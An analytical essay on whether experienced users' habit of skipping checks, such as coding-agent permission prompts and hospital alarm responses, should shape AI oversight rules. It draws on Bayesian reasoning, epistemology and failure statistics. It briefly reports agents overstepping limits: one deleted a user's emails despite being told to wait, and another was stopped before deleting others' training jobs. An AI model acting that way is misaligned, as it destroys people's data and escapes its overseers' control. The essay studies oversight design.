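# Inferring What Oversight Should Be from How Users Behave

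## What experienced users do, and what it is taken to show

Work with risky equipment usually comes with a written procedure that includes checks. Hospitals tell nurses to look at the patient before silencing a monitor, and carmakers tell drivers to keep their eyes on the road while the car steers itself. People who have done such work for years often drop some of these checks. A departure is any difference between the written procedure and what people do, regardless of who is right. Experienced people are sometimes right that the procedure wastes their time, but sometimes they have only been lucky so far.

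Telling those cases apart now matters in practice for AI agents because standards bodies and governments are working out what oversight to ask for. Oversight means what a person does to notice and stop harmful actions by a tool, a machine or a team. If experienced users of an agent have mostly stopped using one form of oversight, a rule that demands it may be pointless, or it may protect them from an accident they have not yet had.

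### Coding agents and permission prompts

A coding agent is an AI model that does programming work by editing files, running commands and fetching material from the network. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy article by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes any agent as working in a loop. The model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished the task or needs something from a person.

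Some of those actions are hard to undo, so the software around the model can pause and ask for permission. This permission prompt typically shows a proposed command with a choice of yes or no. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* stresses that how often the prompts appear is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a manual page for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a Manual mode in which the program asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Per-action approval is oversight in which a person must say yes before each action goes ahead. The main alternative is monitor-and-intervene, in which the tool runs by itself and a person watches and steps in when needed.

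Both have weak points. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a developer who approves `python3 setup.py` has approved whatever code the script contains. The prompt shows only the command, and a single session can bring hundreds of prompts. With monitoring, the user may have trouble stepping in. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent to suggest deletions from an email inbox and to do nothing until told. The same set-up had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but on the much larger real one the instruction apparently dropped out of the model's working memory, and the agent began deleting emails. Yue had to run to the computer because, as Yue wrote in a post quoted in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), "I couldn't stop it from my phone."

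People also oversee agents in ways other than answering prompts and interrupting. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found developers setting limits in advance and reviewing the work afterwards. Someone who answers no prompts and never interrupts may still read every line of the agent's work before releasing it.

### From what people do to what rules should require

In February 2026 Anthropic used records of Claude Code sessions to argue against one kind of rule. The argument of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has four steps:

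1. What Anthropic observed: users with many sessions behind them let the agent run without any approvals about twice as often as newer users do, and they also interrupt it more often.
2. How Anthropic interpreted this: the two changes belong together. Experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in, so they have not necessarily given up oversight.
3. What Anthropic concluded about oversight in general: effective oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and does not require a yes to every action.
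4. What Anthropic recommended: policymakers should not make people approve every action, because such requirements "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The test should be whether people can effectively monitor and intervene.

The first two steps of the argument are about what people do. The third, by using the word "effective", is about what works, and the fourth is about what regulators should require. Getting from the first two steps to the others requires the further premise that experienced users who watch the agent catch at least as many real hazards as they would by approving its actions. The article gives no count of harmful actions that users caught or missed under either style. The number of interruptions is not a substitute, because the common reasons Anthropic lists for interrupting include supplying missing context, the agent being slow, and the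 user wanting to take the next step personally. A user can interrupt often for such reasons and still miss a harmful action. Taking part also does not guarantee independent judgment. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts chose, 86% of the time, the option that the experimenters had randomly assigned the agent to favour.

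Anthropic's researchers hedge much of this. They write that experienced users "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight" and that the interruptions indicate "some form of active monitoring". They "avoid making strong prescriptions" and give confident advice only about what regulators should leave alone. In a footnote, they add that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the shift may reflect the product's design, and that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. They also acknowledge there that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, and that the shift may be slower or look different where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. With these qualifications, they are making the fairly modest claim that mandatory approval does not necessarily help.

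Later accounts tended to drop the qualifications. In March, Anthropic (2026) wrote in comments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, "Oversight has not decreased, it has moved." Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a security commentary, describes "a deliberate shift in oversight strategy". Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* credits users with "a more refined sense of when oversight is required". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less enthusiastic about the same numbers, noting that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

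The March comments contain the best case for letting behaviour count. Anthropic argues that oversight which assumes experienced users engage more with permission prompts would be "designed for users who do not exist". It is right that a prompt people click through, out of what it calls "consent fatigue", protects less than it seems to on paper. But that is a reason to doubt the prompt, and it leaves open whether watching does any better. Anthropic itself keeps per-action approval as "an important backstop" in the same document. It also says that approving everything would remove much of the efficiency benefit of agents, in which the company has a commercial stake. That month, CCC and CRA (2026), two bodies that represent American computing researchers, instead advised NIST to define review and approval gates for AI-written contributions and to set criteria for when human oversight is adequate.

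In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that on several paid plans a second AI model would review actions in the user's place. The company noted that users approve 97% of permission prompts and took this as a sign that many click through reflexively. In February, it had interpreted users' decisions to waive the prompts as an exercise of judgment. Both interpretations may be true, but the approval rate establishes neither, since careful users would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless, and Anthropic grants that most probably are. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because users may approve out of fatigue.

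### Four explanations for one silenced alarm

An experienced nurse may silence a bedside monitor's alarm without going to look, although the procedure requires more. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a study of intensive care units, counts a response as effective only if the nurse checks the type of alarm, interprets the signs, and then deals with the cause or informs a doctor.

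Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017), in *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, found that under 1% of the alarms in a children's hospital needed action. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* gives the counts as 50 out of 11,745. That share is the base rate, which is how often a hazard occurs among all the cases checked. A nurse who answered every alarm would have made about 235 trips for each one that needed action, so it is easy to understand why a nurse might not. Nurses with less than a year's experience were among the quickest to respond, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*. There are at least four possible explanations for why more experienced nurses were slower.

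One is skilled adaptation, in which the person has learned where the check is useless, so departing from it keeps or improves safety. The nurse may recognize a loose sensor from the pattern of the alarm. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) found that in newborn intensive care many critical alarms sound while the nurse is already in the room, probably because the care itself sets them off. In the children's hospital, nurses also responded faster to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, which fits the idea that they were sorting alarms rather than ignoring them all.

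Complacency is checking a usually reliable system less than its real failure rate warrants. For example, someone might ignore an alarm because the last two hundred meant nothing. A nurse quoted in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* said of an alarm that keeps sounding for a patient who has been in the hospital for days, "I would just press the button to silence it." Whether that is complacency depends on how often such an alarm is real for such a patient, and a nurse who has stopped checking can't easily find that out.

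In normalization of deviance, a group gradually accepts a known departure from proper practice as normal because nothing bad has followed. *Out of this world* attributes the term to the sociologist Diane Vaughan. Here the nurse's own experience with alarms hardly matters, because everyone on the ward silences them and new arrivals pick up the habit. An interviewee in *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* recalled a clinician who at first found the hospital's process for obtaining blood oddly loose but came to accept it as the way things were. Staff may report such problems early on, as *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* notes, but the practice continues, no harm follows, and it becomes the norm.

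Finally, the difference between experienced and new users may be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who stays or which tasks they take, not from learning. The nurses who ran to every alarm may have worn themselves out and left, or the ward may give experienced nurses the more stable patients. *Adverse Moral Selection* raises the question of who remains in clinical work, since the clinicians most devoted to their patients may suffer most when the system prevents them from helping. In *Critical Care Nurses’ Practices in Clinical Alarm Management*, nurses with more years of experience tended to have slightly lower scores for alarm practice (a correlation of −0.15), but comparing nurses of different seniority in one survey cannot separate learning from selection. The Claude Code comparison has the same problem, since users with hundreds of sessions are the ones who did not give up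 early.

These explanations can combine. *Why digital health fails silently* observes that workarounds keep care going but can also hide a system's weaknesses and become routine. A departure may begin as a skilled response to conditions that justify it and continue long after those conditions have gone.

When a user skips a check, the harm may fall on someone else. Silencing an alarm saves the nurse a walk, but if the alarm was real, the patient is harmed. One nurse in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* told of a colleague whose patient's blood pressure dropped while the alarm was silenced; resuscitation succeeded, but the patient recovered less well than hoped. Coding agents can also put people other than the user at risk. Anthropic reports that its automated check stopped an agent inside the company from making deletions that would have ended training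 jobs running on hundreds of processors, a loss that could have affected people well beyond the user. Users may therefore judge their own risks quite accurately and still check less than the people around them would want.

### What each explanation predicts

A nurse pressing a button is consistent with all four explanations. Telling them apart requires looking at the detection rate (the share of real hazards that a check or a person catches), the harm that follows, and how the same person changes over time.

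| Explanation | Detection of real hazards | Outcomes | The same person over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled adaptation | Holds steady or rises; the skipped checks are the useless ones | As good as under the procedure, or better | Becomes more selective, checking less only where hazards are absent |
| Complacency | Falls, even for serious hazards, and most after long quiet spells | Looks fine until a rare failure, then worse | Checks less as uneventful time passes, and more for a while after a scare |
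| Normalization of deviance | People see the warning sign but no longer treat it as one | Looks fine for a long time, then an accident with known forerunners | Moves toward the local habit, whatever the person's own experience |
| Selection | Veterans and novices differ less once they face the same cases | Follow the people and the tasks, not the years of practice | Changes little |

Good outcomes over a short period are weak evidence of skill, because skilled and complacent users get similar results until a hazard arrives. Whether users detect hazards is better evidence, but real hazards are too rare for most workplaces to measure detection during normal work. Researchers therefore use planted hazards, which are harmless imitations of dangerous cases, to see whether people catch them. Even a change in one person's behavior can be ambiguous. In the children's hospital, nurses responded faster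 if they had earlier met an alarm that needed intervention. The earlier alarm may have made them less complacent, or they may have reasonably judged that the patient was sicker than most.

The evidence on these predictions comes from theory and laboratory work on learning from rare failures, usage records and surveys of developers, and tests with planted hazards. Field studies of drivers, accident investigations, medical audits and trials, and measurements of computer security habits add cases from older fields. Courts and regulators have faced the same question in deciding how far custom, meaning what members of a trade or profession usually do, determines what they ought to do.

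## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a safety rule

Suppose a regulator knows only that experienced users of a tool have stopped making a check that the written procedure requires. How much this should change the regulator's opinion of the check depends on whether the same users would also have stopped if the check were necessary, which the regulator has not seen.

### Would they have kept a check that mattered?

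Bayes' rule gives how much the fact that experts have dropped the check should change the odds that people can safely drop it. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability that experts would drop the check if people could safely do so, divided by the probability that experts would drop it if people could not.

Suppose the regulator thinks a check is equally likely to be safe or unsafe to drop, and then sees experts drop it. If experts drop the check 90% of the time when that is safe and 10% of the time when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 9, and the probability that dropping it is safe rises from 50% to 90%. Now suppose the experts cannot see the failures, and so drop the check 80% of the time even when that is unsafe. The ratio is then 90/80, or 1.125, and the same behaviour raises the probability only to about 53%.

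Adding more experts may not help much. If ten experts independently dropped the check in the second case, the ratio would be 1.125 to the tenth power, or about 3.2, and the probability would reach 76%. But people who use the same tool share its default settings and copy one another. If all ten dropped the check for the same reason, they count as one expert. In this case, the regulator would learn more from an expert who kept the check than from one who dropped it. Experts keep a necessary check 20% of the time and a useless one 10% of the time, so seeing one expert keep it lowers the probability that dropping it is safe, from 50% to 33%.

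The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a similar test for knowledge in 1981. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) calls a belief sensitive if the person would not hold it were it false. (Nozick's own word was "variation", according to *The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology*.) *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) illustrates the test with two lottery players. One believes that a ticket has lost because the odds against it were a million to one. The other has looked up the winning numbers in a newspaper and, allowing for misprints, also has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Most people would say that only the second player knows the ticket has lost. If it had won, the newspaper would very probably have shown that, but the odds would have been the same. An expert who skips a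 check because nothing has ever gone wrong is like the first player if a missed hazard would have left no visible trace.

Roush, in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, defines the condition by two probabilities: a person tracks the truth if they are likely to believe a claim when it is true and unlikely to believe it when it is false. Those are the two percentages in the calculation above. Roush uses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Adler, in which one widget in a thousand is defective. One inspector, Smith, ignores the defect detector and approves every widget. Another, Jones, uses the detector, which errs three times in a thousand. Out of a million widgets, Smith makes 1,000 mistakes and Jones about 3,000, so Smith is right more often. But Smith sends all 1,000 defective widgets to market, and Jones sends only about 3, while wrongly holding back 2,997 good ones.

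A developer who approves every request from a coding agent is in Smith's position. If 97% of the requests are harmless, the developer is right 97% of the time but catches none of the harmful ones. Roush points out that whether this is a bad policy depends on the product. It may be fine for can openers, but not for the masks that protect health workers from infection. Smith's record also depends on the batch. If half of 10,000 widgets were defective, Smith would be wrong about 5,000 of them, while the detector's error rate would hardly change. Similarly, approving everything may work for months on small, familiar tasks and then fail badly on a different kind of task, even though the user's habits haven't changed.

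Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a condition on knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The main complaint is that it has absurd consequences. It allows that George knows he has hands, but not that he knows he isn't a handless victim of a deceiving demon, since the demon's victim would believe the same thing. Ernest Sosa proposed replacing it with a condition philosophers call safety, which requires that the belief be true in all nearby situations where the person holds it. By that standard, an expert who couldn't notice a hazard might still know that a check is pointless, provided that no hazard could easily have arisen. This doesn't help a regulator much, because the regulator is trying to find out whether a hazard could easily have arisen. The demon example also matters less when sensitivity is used to judge how much a piece of evidence is worth.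 *Sensitivity and Closure* (Roush 2012) notes that Nozick used it this way too. Enoch and colleagues likewise assume only that something close to sensitivity matters, not that knowledge requires it.

### Wants, judgments and mistakes

Even someone who could predict a user's every click might not know what the user was trying to achieve. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a version of this for inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour.

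They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner, p, is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including all the person's skill, biases and blunders. The resulting behaviour in every possible situation is the policy, π, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to recover both p and R.

Take a user who approves everything. The obvious explanations are that the user wants safe work and has correctly judged the requests harmless, or wants safe work and has judged badly. But these fit the behaviour equally well:

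- The user values nothing at all and presses "yes" mechanically.
- The user values pressing "yes" for its own sake and is perfectly rational about it.
- The user hates pressing "yes" and always picks the worst available option.

Any reward function fits the user's behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores it and always presses "yes". Watching the user for longer does not help, since the proof already assumes the observer knows the policy completely.

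Choosing the simplest explanation probably won't lead to the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. The silly explanations are short by this measure, because a program that already reproduces the user's behaviour needs only a few more instructions to produce any of them. The sensible explanation is probably longer, they argue, because it also has to specify which of the user's habits are errors and how large each error is. Simplicity also doesn't determine whether the user wants safe work or damage. A user who wants safe work and pursues it with some competence behaves exactly like an imaginary user who wants damage but whose planner works against that goal, and the descriptions of the two are about equally long.

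The claim that the sensible explanation is far from the simplest is less secure than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it only as a conjecture, backed by informal arguments. One could reply that people's behaviour does come from something like wants and judgments, so a description in those terms may be the shortest. The same method also produces absurd rivals in physics, such as a "law of nature" that just lists everything that ever happens, yet physicists still prefer simple laws. The backwards user is harder to dismiss on grounds of simplicity, since that description is only a couple of symbols longer than the sensible one.

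People rule out the explanation that developers want their files deleted by relying on what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are shared beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. But these assumptions don't rule out several ordinary explanations. The user may be a good judge of requests, a poor one, tired, or indifferent because someone else would suffer the loss. Concluding from the clicks that experienced users judge well therefore requires an assumption about their judgment that the clicks did not show.

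Other kinds of data can narrow this down. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that she will probably lose. These opposite motives lead to the same call, but knowing whether she consulted the cards or Bob's face would separate them. Similarly, it would help to know whether a developer opened the script before approving it.

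Observing Alice when she already knows Bob's hand would also help. The same idea works for agents. If users reject an action clearly labelled as destructive, they presumably want to prevent damage. If they then approve the same kind of action without a label, they are failing to notice that it is destructive. These observations still require some interpretation. In a later exchange with Armstrong, the commenter Steven Byrnes guessed that, on Armstrong's view, even a perfect model of someone's brain would not be enough without a rule for inferring beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

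Economists face a milder version of the problem. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, which explain people's choices, from normative preferences, which represent their actual interests. They expect the two to diverge when people passively accept a default, when the choice is complex, when people have little personal experience of the results, when someone is marketing to them, or when the benefits and drawbacks come at different times.

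Defaults can have a very large effect on what people do. At four American companies, 25% to 43% of new employees were in the retirement plan after six months if they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% if the company enrolled them automatically. This difference does not show that the second group cared more about saving for old age. Similarly, when a software company changes an agent's default mode, the number of people who then use that mode is weak evidence of what they think of it.

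Timing can have a subtler effect. Beshears and colleagues consider a person who gives any future effort or benefit half the weight of an immediate one. A task takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 one period later. In advance, the task is worth −2 + 3 = 1, so the person plans to do it. When the time comes, it is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so the person doesn't do it. In the same way, a developer can sincerely plan to review an agent's changes tomorrow, then decide against it each time the next day comes. We cannot tell from these choices alone which one reflects the developer's real preference.

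Beshears and colleagues still use behaviour as evidence, but they suggest making people choose without a default, asking them what they think they should do, and giving more weight to those who have substantial training and no conflict of interest. Averaging over many people can also help, but only if individual errors roughly cancel. When workers put their retirement savings into their own employer's shares, the errors don't cancel because they all go in the same direction. A more ambitious method is to build a statistical model of both preferences and biases, then state openly which of the estimated preferences should count.

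Another of their suggestions supports Anthropic's approach of learning from experienced users. They argue that in most stable environments, choices made after long experience are closer to people's interests than early ones, so experienced users' choices deserve more weight. Their evidence is that new credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as those with at least four years' experience, and each time they pay a fee, the chance of paying it again the next month drops by a third. The comparison allows for fixed differences between people, so it does not merely reflect careless customers leaving.

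The main question is whether supervising an agent resembles paying a credit card bill. A cardholder who makes a mistake gets a clear charge in their own name within weeks, and can recognize what they did wrong. A developer who approves a harmful command may find out long afterwards or never. Such events are also rare, which affects how people learn from them, and the environment changes as companies replace the models that drive the agents. I therefore expect long experience to teach users a good deal about the annoyance of prompts, which they meet every day, and much less about the hazards.

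### A sensible choice for the user, and a costly one for everyone else

The fee is also charged to the person who made the mistake. When most of the loss falls on others, as with a silenced alarm, even the choice of a user who learned perfectly would not be a good guide to what a rule should require.

A user who cares only about their own losses will make a check if

c < p × d × L

where c is the cost of making the check, p is the probability that the action is hazardous, d is the detection rate and L is what the user loses if a hazard gets through. Suppose a check costs 8 cents, which is about five seconds of a developer who costs $58 an hour. One action in 10,000 is hazardous, and the check catches half of the hazards. If a hazard that gets through costs the user $1,000, the check is worth 0.0001 × 0.5 × $1,000, or 5 cents. The user is right to skip it. If the same hazard costs everyone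 together $100,000, the check is worth $5, more than sixty times what it costs.

Skipping the checks is a reasonable choice for this user, not a sign of complacency or confusion. Over 10,000 actions, checking would cost the user $800 in time and save them $500 on average, though it would save everyone together $50,000. The security researcher Cormac Herley has compared costs in a similar way to argue that computer users often have good reason to ignore security advice.

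With these figures, the formula implies that such a user benefits from skipping the check whenever fewer than 1.6 actions in 10,000 are hazardous. For everyone together, the check remains worthwhile until hazards fall below 1.6 in a million. So if well-informed users skip the check, the regulator can conclude that the hazard rate is below the first figure but cannot tell whether it is below the second. Throughout the hundredfold range between the two figures, the users are right about their own interests and the check is still worth requiring.

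A rule should not always require the check. If only one action in a million were hazardous, the check would be worth 5 cents to everyone together, less than it costs, and experts who dropped it would harm nobody. The check's value also depends on the detection rate, d, which should count only the extra hazards the check catches. If a user who watches the agent would already catch 40% of hazards, and approving each action raises that to 50%, then d is 0.1 and the check is worth $1 to everyone together and 1 cent to the user. For users who click through prompts without reading them, d is close to zero.

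Some measures can bring the two calculations closer together without forcing anyone to check. In this example, the user would choose to check if they bore $1,600 of the $100,000 loss, or if better software cut the cost of a check to under 5 cents.

### The case for trusting practitioners

All these calculations assume that somebody knows p and d. A regulator usually does not, and the user may have a much better idea. The economist Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning rests on this difference in knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he held that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. He argued that statistics cannot convey such knowledge to a central authority, because statisticians have to lump together things whose differences may be decisive, and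 that the decision should therefore lie with the "man on the spot".

The argument is strong for safety checks, as a variation on the example shows. An average of one hazard in 10,000 actions could mean that 99 of every 100 actions are harmless and the other carries a 1% risk. A developer who can tell which is which, perhaps from knowing which folders have backups, will check only the risky action. That check is worth $5 even to the developer alone, so the developer will make it without a rule. For every 100 actions, the developer spends 8 cents and catches as many hazards as someone who follows the rule and spends $8. If experienced users can really sort actions this way, requiring them to approve every action wastes 99% of the effort.

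Hayek thought that people need more than local knowledge to decide well. They also need to know how their decisions affect the rest of the economy, and they learn this from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, even if they do not know why it is scarce. A developer deciding whether to read a command sees no price that reflects the harm a mistake would do to colleagues or customers. Legal liability or insurance premiums might supply one. Without such a price, Hayek's argument supports leaving users to judge how likely a hazard is, but gives no reason to think they will allow for other people's losses.

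Users may also be able to sort actions without being able to explain how, so a regulator has good reason not to treat a missing explanation as a sign that they can't. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observes that people can ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance, and that doctors learn much of diagnosis through practice at the bedside and not from books. Polanyi also thought that attending to the parts of a skill disrupts it, as when a batsman misses the stroke because he looks at the bat instead of the ball. If supervising an agent is a skill of this sort, prompts about single commands could make an expert worse at noticing that the work as a whole is going wrong.

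An experiment that Polanyi describes also shows that such skill depends on prompt and reliable feedback. Researchers briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects soon came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, yet when asked which syllables brought it, they named the wrong ones. They had learned from the shocks something they could not state, much as a cyclist learns from falling off after leaning too far. The researchers did not need the subjects' own accounts to confirm the skill, since they could compare the subjects' reactions with the syllables that had brought shocks. A regulator could test supervisors of agents in the same way, by measuring what they catch without requiring them to explain how.

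Hayek noted that people constantly follow rules they do not understand, and that these rules grew out of habits that had proved successful. Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, counts tradition and inherited practices as a kind of knowledge. On this view, a trade's long-standing practice may have good reasons behind it that no living practitioner could give, so an outsider should hesitate before overruling it.

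That is a sensible presumption, but it works only if bad practices tend to die out. Their failures have to be noticeable, and have to either hurt the people who could change the practice or put those people out of business. Conditions also have to stay similar long enough for past success to remain relevant. Even then, survival shows only that a practice has been good enough to last. Hayek himself rejected the idea that spontaneous growth miraculously produces the best possible system, calling it a distortion.

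Habits of supervising coding agents are too new to have passed such a test. The presumption may even favour the written procedure, because the procedure can be the older custom. On a hospital ward, for example, staff may have been looking at the patient before silencing the alarm long before they started silencing it from the doorway.

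## What people learn from experience when failures are rare

A nurse who has silenced thousands of alarms may or may not have learned which ones matter. That depends on how often real emergencies occur and on whether the nurse finds out after ignoring one.

### When experience makes good judges

Psychologists used to disagree about whether to trust an expert's intuition. Gary Klein had come to admire the fire commanders he studied, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong. They expected to disagree, but after comparing their views for several years, they agreed on two conditions for skill in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The environment must offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and people must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with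 rapid, unequivocal feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions of this kind.

Fire commanders largely meet the conditions, because a building about to collapse probably gives early signs and the commander soon sees whether it collapsed. Stock traders don't meet them. If public information could predict how a share will do, the price would already reflect it, so there is nothing for a trader to learn, even over decades of practice.

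Kahneman and Klein also describe nurses in newborn intensive care who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests were positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a range of cues, some missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme. A rule requiring these nurses to wait for the blood test would have made them worse at their work.

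Nobody can identify such nurses by asking how confident they feel. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt confident about each new candidate. Confidence depends largely on whether the available information is consistent, and a small amount of poor information can be very consistent.

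The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment kind if its feedback is accurate and plentiful, and wicked if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, quotes Hogarth's example of each. A weather forecaster works in a kind environment, because the next day's weather shows whether the forecast was right. An emergency room physician works in a wicked one, because patients move on and the physician often doesn't hear what happened to them.

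People can be skilled at one part of a job but not another. Forecasters predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail, and auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think that such "fractionated expertise" is the rule. Even with an experienced developer or nurse, it therefore matters whether their experience covers the hazard that the check is for.

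Plentiful feedback can also mislead. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a New York physician who became known for diagnosing typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. The diagnoses kept proving right because the physician was spreading the disease by hand.

Hogarth and colleagues explain wickedness as a mismatch between the cases people learn from and the cases they later have to judge. Some cases may be missing, as when a personnel manager hires only applicants with high test scores and never finds out how the others would have performed. The cases may also have changed, as when the local university lowers its standards and the manager does not notice. A larger sample might not fix such mismatches.

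Skipping a check can create the first kind of gap. A developer who stops reading commands before approving them no longer sees how many are dangerous, and learns of the dangerous ones only if they do visible damage. Replacing the model inside a coding agent can create the other kind, because the developer's experience comes from a different system.

### Two hundred uses without a failure

Even when everyone notices every failure, rarity alone can keep experienced people from learning much. Suppose a tool fails badly once in 1,000 uses. The chance of getting through 200 uses without a failure is 0.999 to the power of 200, or 82%. Among 1,000 people with 200 uses each, about 819 will have seen no failure, 164 will have seen one, and 17 will have seen more than one. Nobody can observe the true rate of 0.1% in 200 uses. Most will observe 0%, and those who see a single failure will observe 0.5%,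 five times the true rate.

In their 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand gave a simple way to work out what the 819 can conclude. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the "rule of three". After 200 uses without a failure, a person can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/200, or 1.5%, which is fifteen times the rate in the example.

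| Uses without a failure | Share of users with such a record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Failure rates the record rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | Above about 6% |
| 200 | 82% | Above about 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | Above about 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | Above about 0.1% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give the rule for samples of more than 30 and urge surgeons to remember it when they have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. The rule also applies to the 8-cent check discussed earlier. To be confident that hazards are below the user's own limit of 1.6 in 10,000 actions, a user would need nearly 19,000 actions without an incident. For everyone's limit of 1.6 in a million, the user would need nearly 1.9 million.

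If some failures go unnoticed, the record proves even less. Someone who notices only one failure in ten, and has noticed none in 200 uses, can rule out only failure rates above about 15%.

Pooling users' records makes the failure rate much easier to estimate. The 1,000 people in the example have 200,000 uses between them and should have seen about 200 failures. The actual count might be 172 or 228 by chance, but either would put the rate close to 0.1%. A company that logs every session can therefore estimate the rate much better than any of its expert users can from their own experience, provided that the failures get into the log.

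Critics of the rule of three note that it gives only an upper limit and ignores whatever else a person knows about the tool. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the failure-free record with a prior, which is an estimate made before seeing the record, based on all the available information. Supposedly neutral priors can give different results. After 200 uses without a failure, one common choice (treating all rates as equally likely) gives an estimate of about 0.5%, and another, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.25%. If earlier records are worth one failure in 1,000 uses, the 200 new uses lower the estimate only from 0.1% to 0.083%, so it still depends mostly on the earlier records.

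*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the rule can make comparisons incoherent. Suppose an old tool failed twice in 400 uses and a new one has not failed in 200. Someone who compares the old tool's observed rate of 0.5% with the rule's 1.5% for the new one will conclude that the new tool fails three times as often, although it has the better record. So the rule is useful for showing how little a record without failures proves, but 1.5% is not an estimate of how often the new tool fails.

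### How people treat a rare loss

In principle, people could allow for how little experience they have. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether they do in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), which gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two buttons, one for each gamble, and each press drew a result from that gamble. They could press as often as they liked before deciding which gamble to play for money.

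One of the six choices resembles a decision about a safety check. The students could lose 3 points for certain, which is like running the check, or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. In the button-pressing group, all 12 students who had seen the 32-point loss less than 10% of the time took the gamble, while 6 of the other 13 did.

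The students who pressed buttons stopped early, after a median of 15 presses across both buttons. Across all six problems, 78% of them had seen the rare event less often than its probability implied. This tends to happen with small samples. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% event, about 392 of them will see it less often than the expected two times and 323 more often. The students also gave more weight to recent draws. The later half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half.

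Craig Fox and Liat Hadar suggested in 2006 that the result was largely due to sampling error, since people who have never seen a loss can hardly give it the right weight. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that sampling error does not fully explain the effect. The dispute matters for oversight because showing experienced users the pooled records should correct their habits if they lack only information, but may not if they neglect rare failures even when they know the odds.

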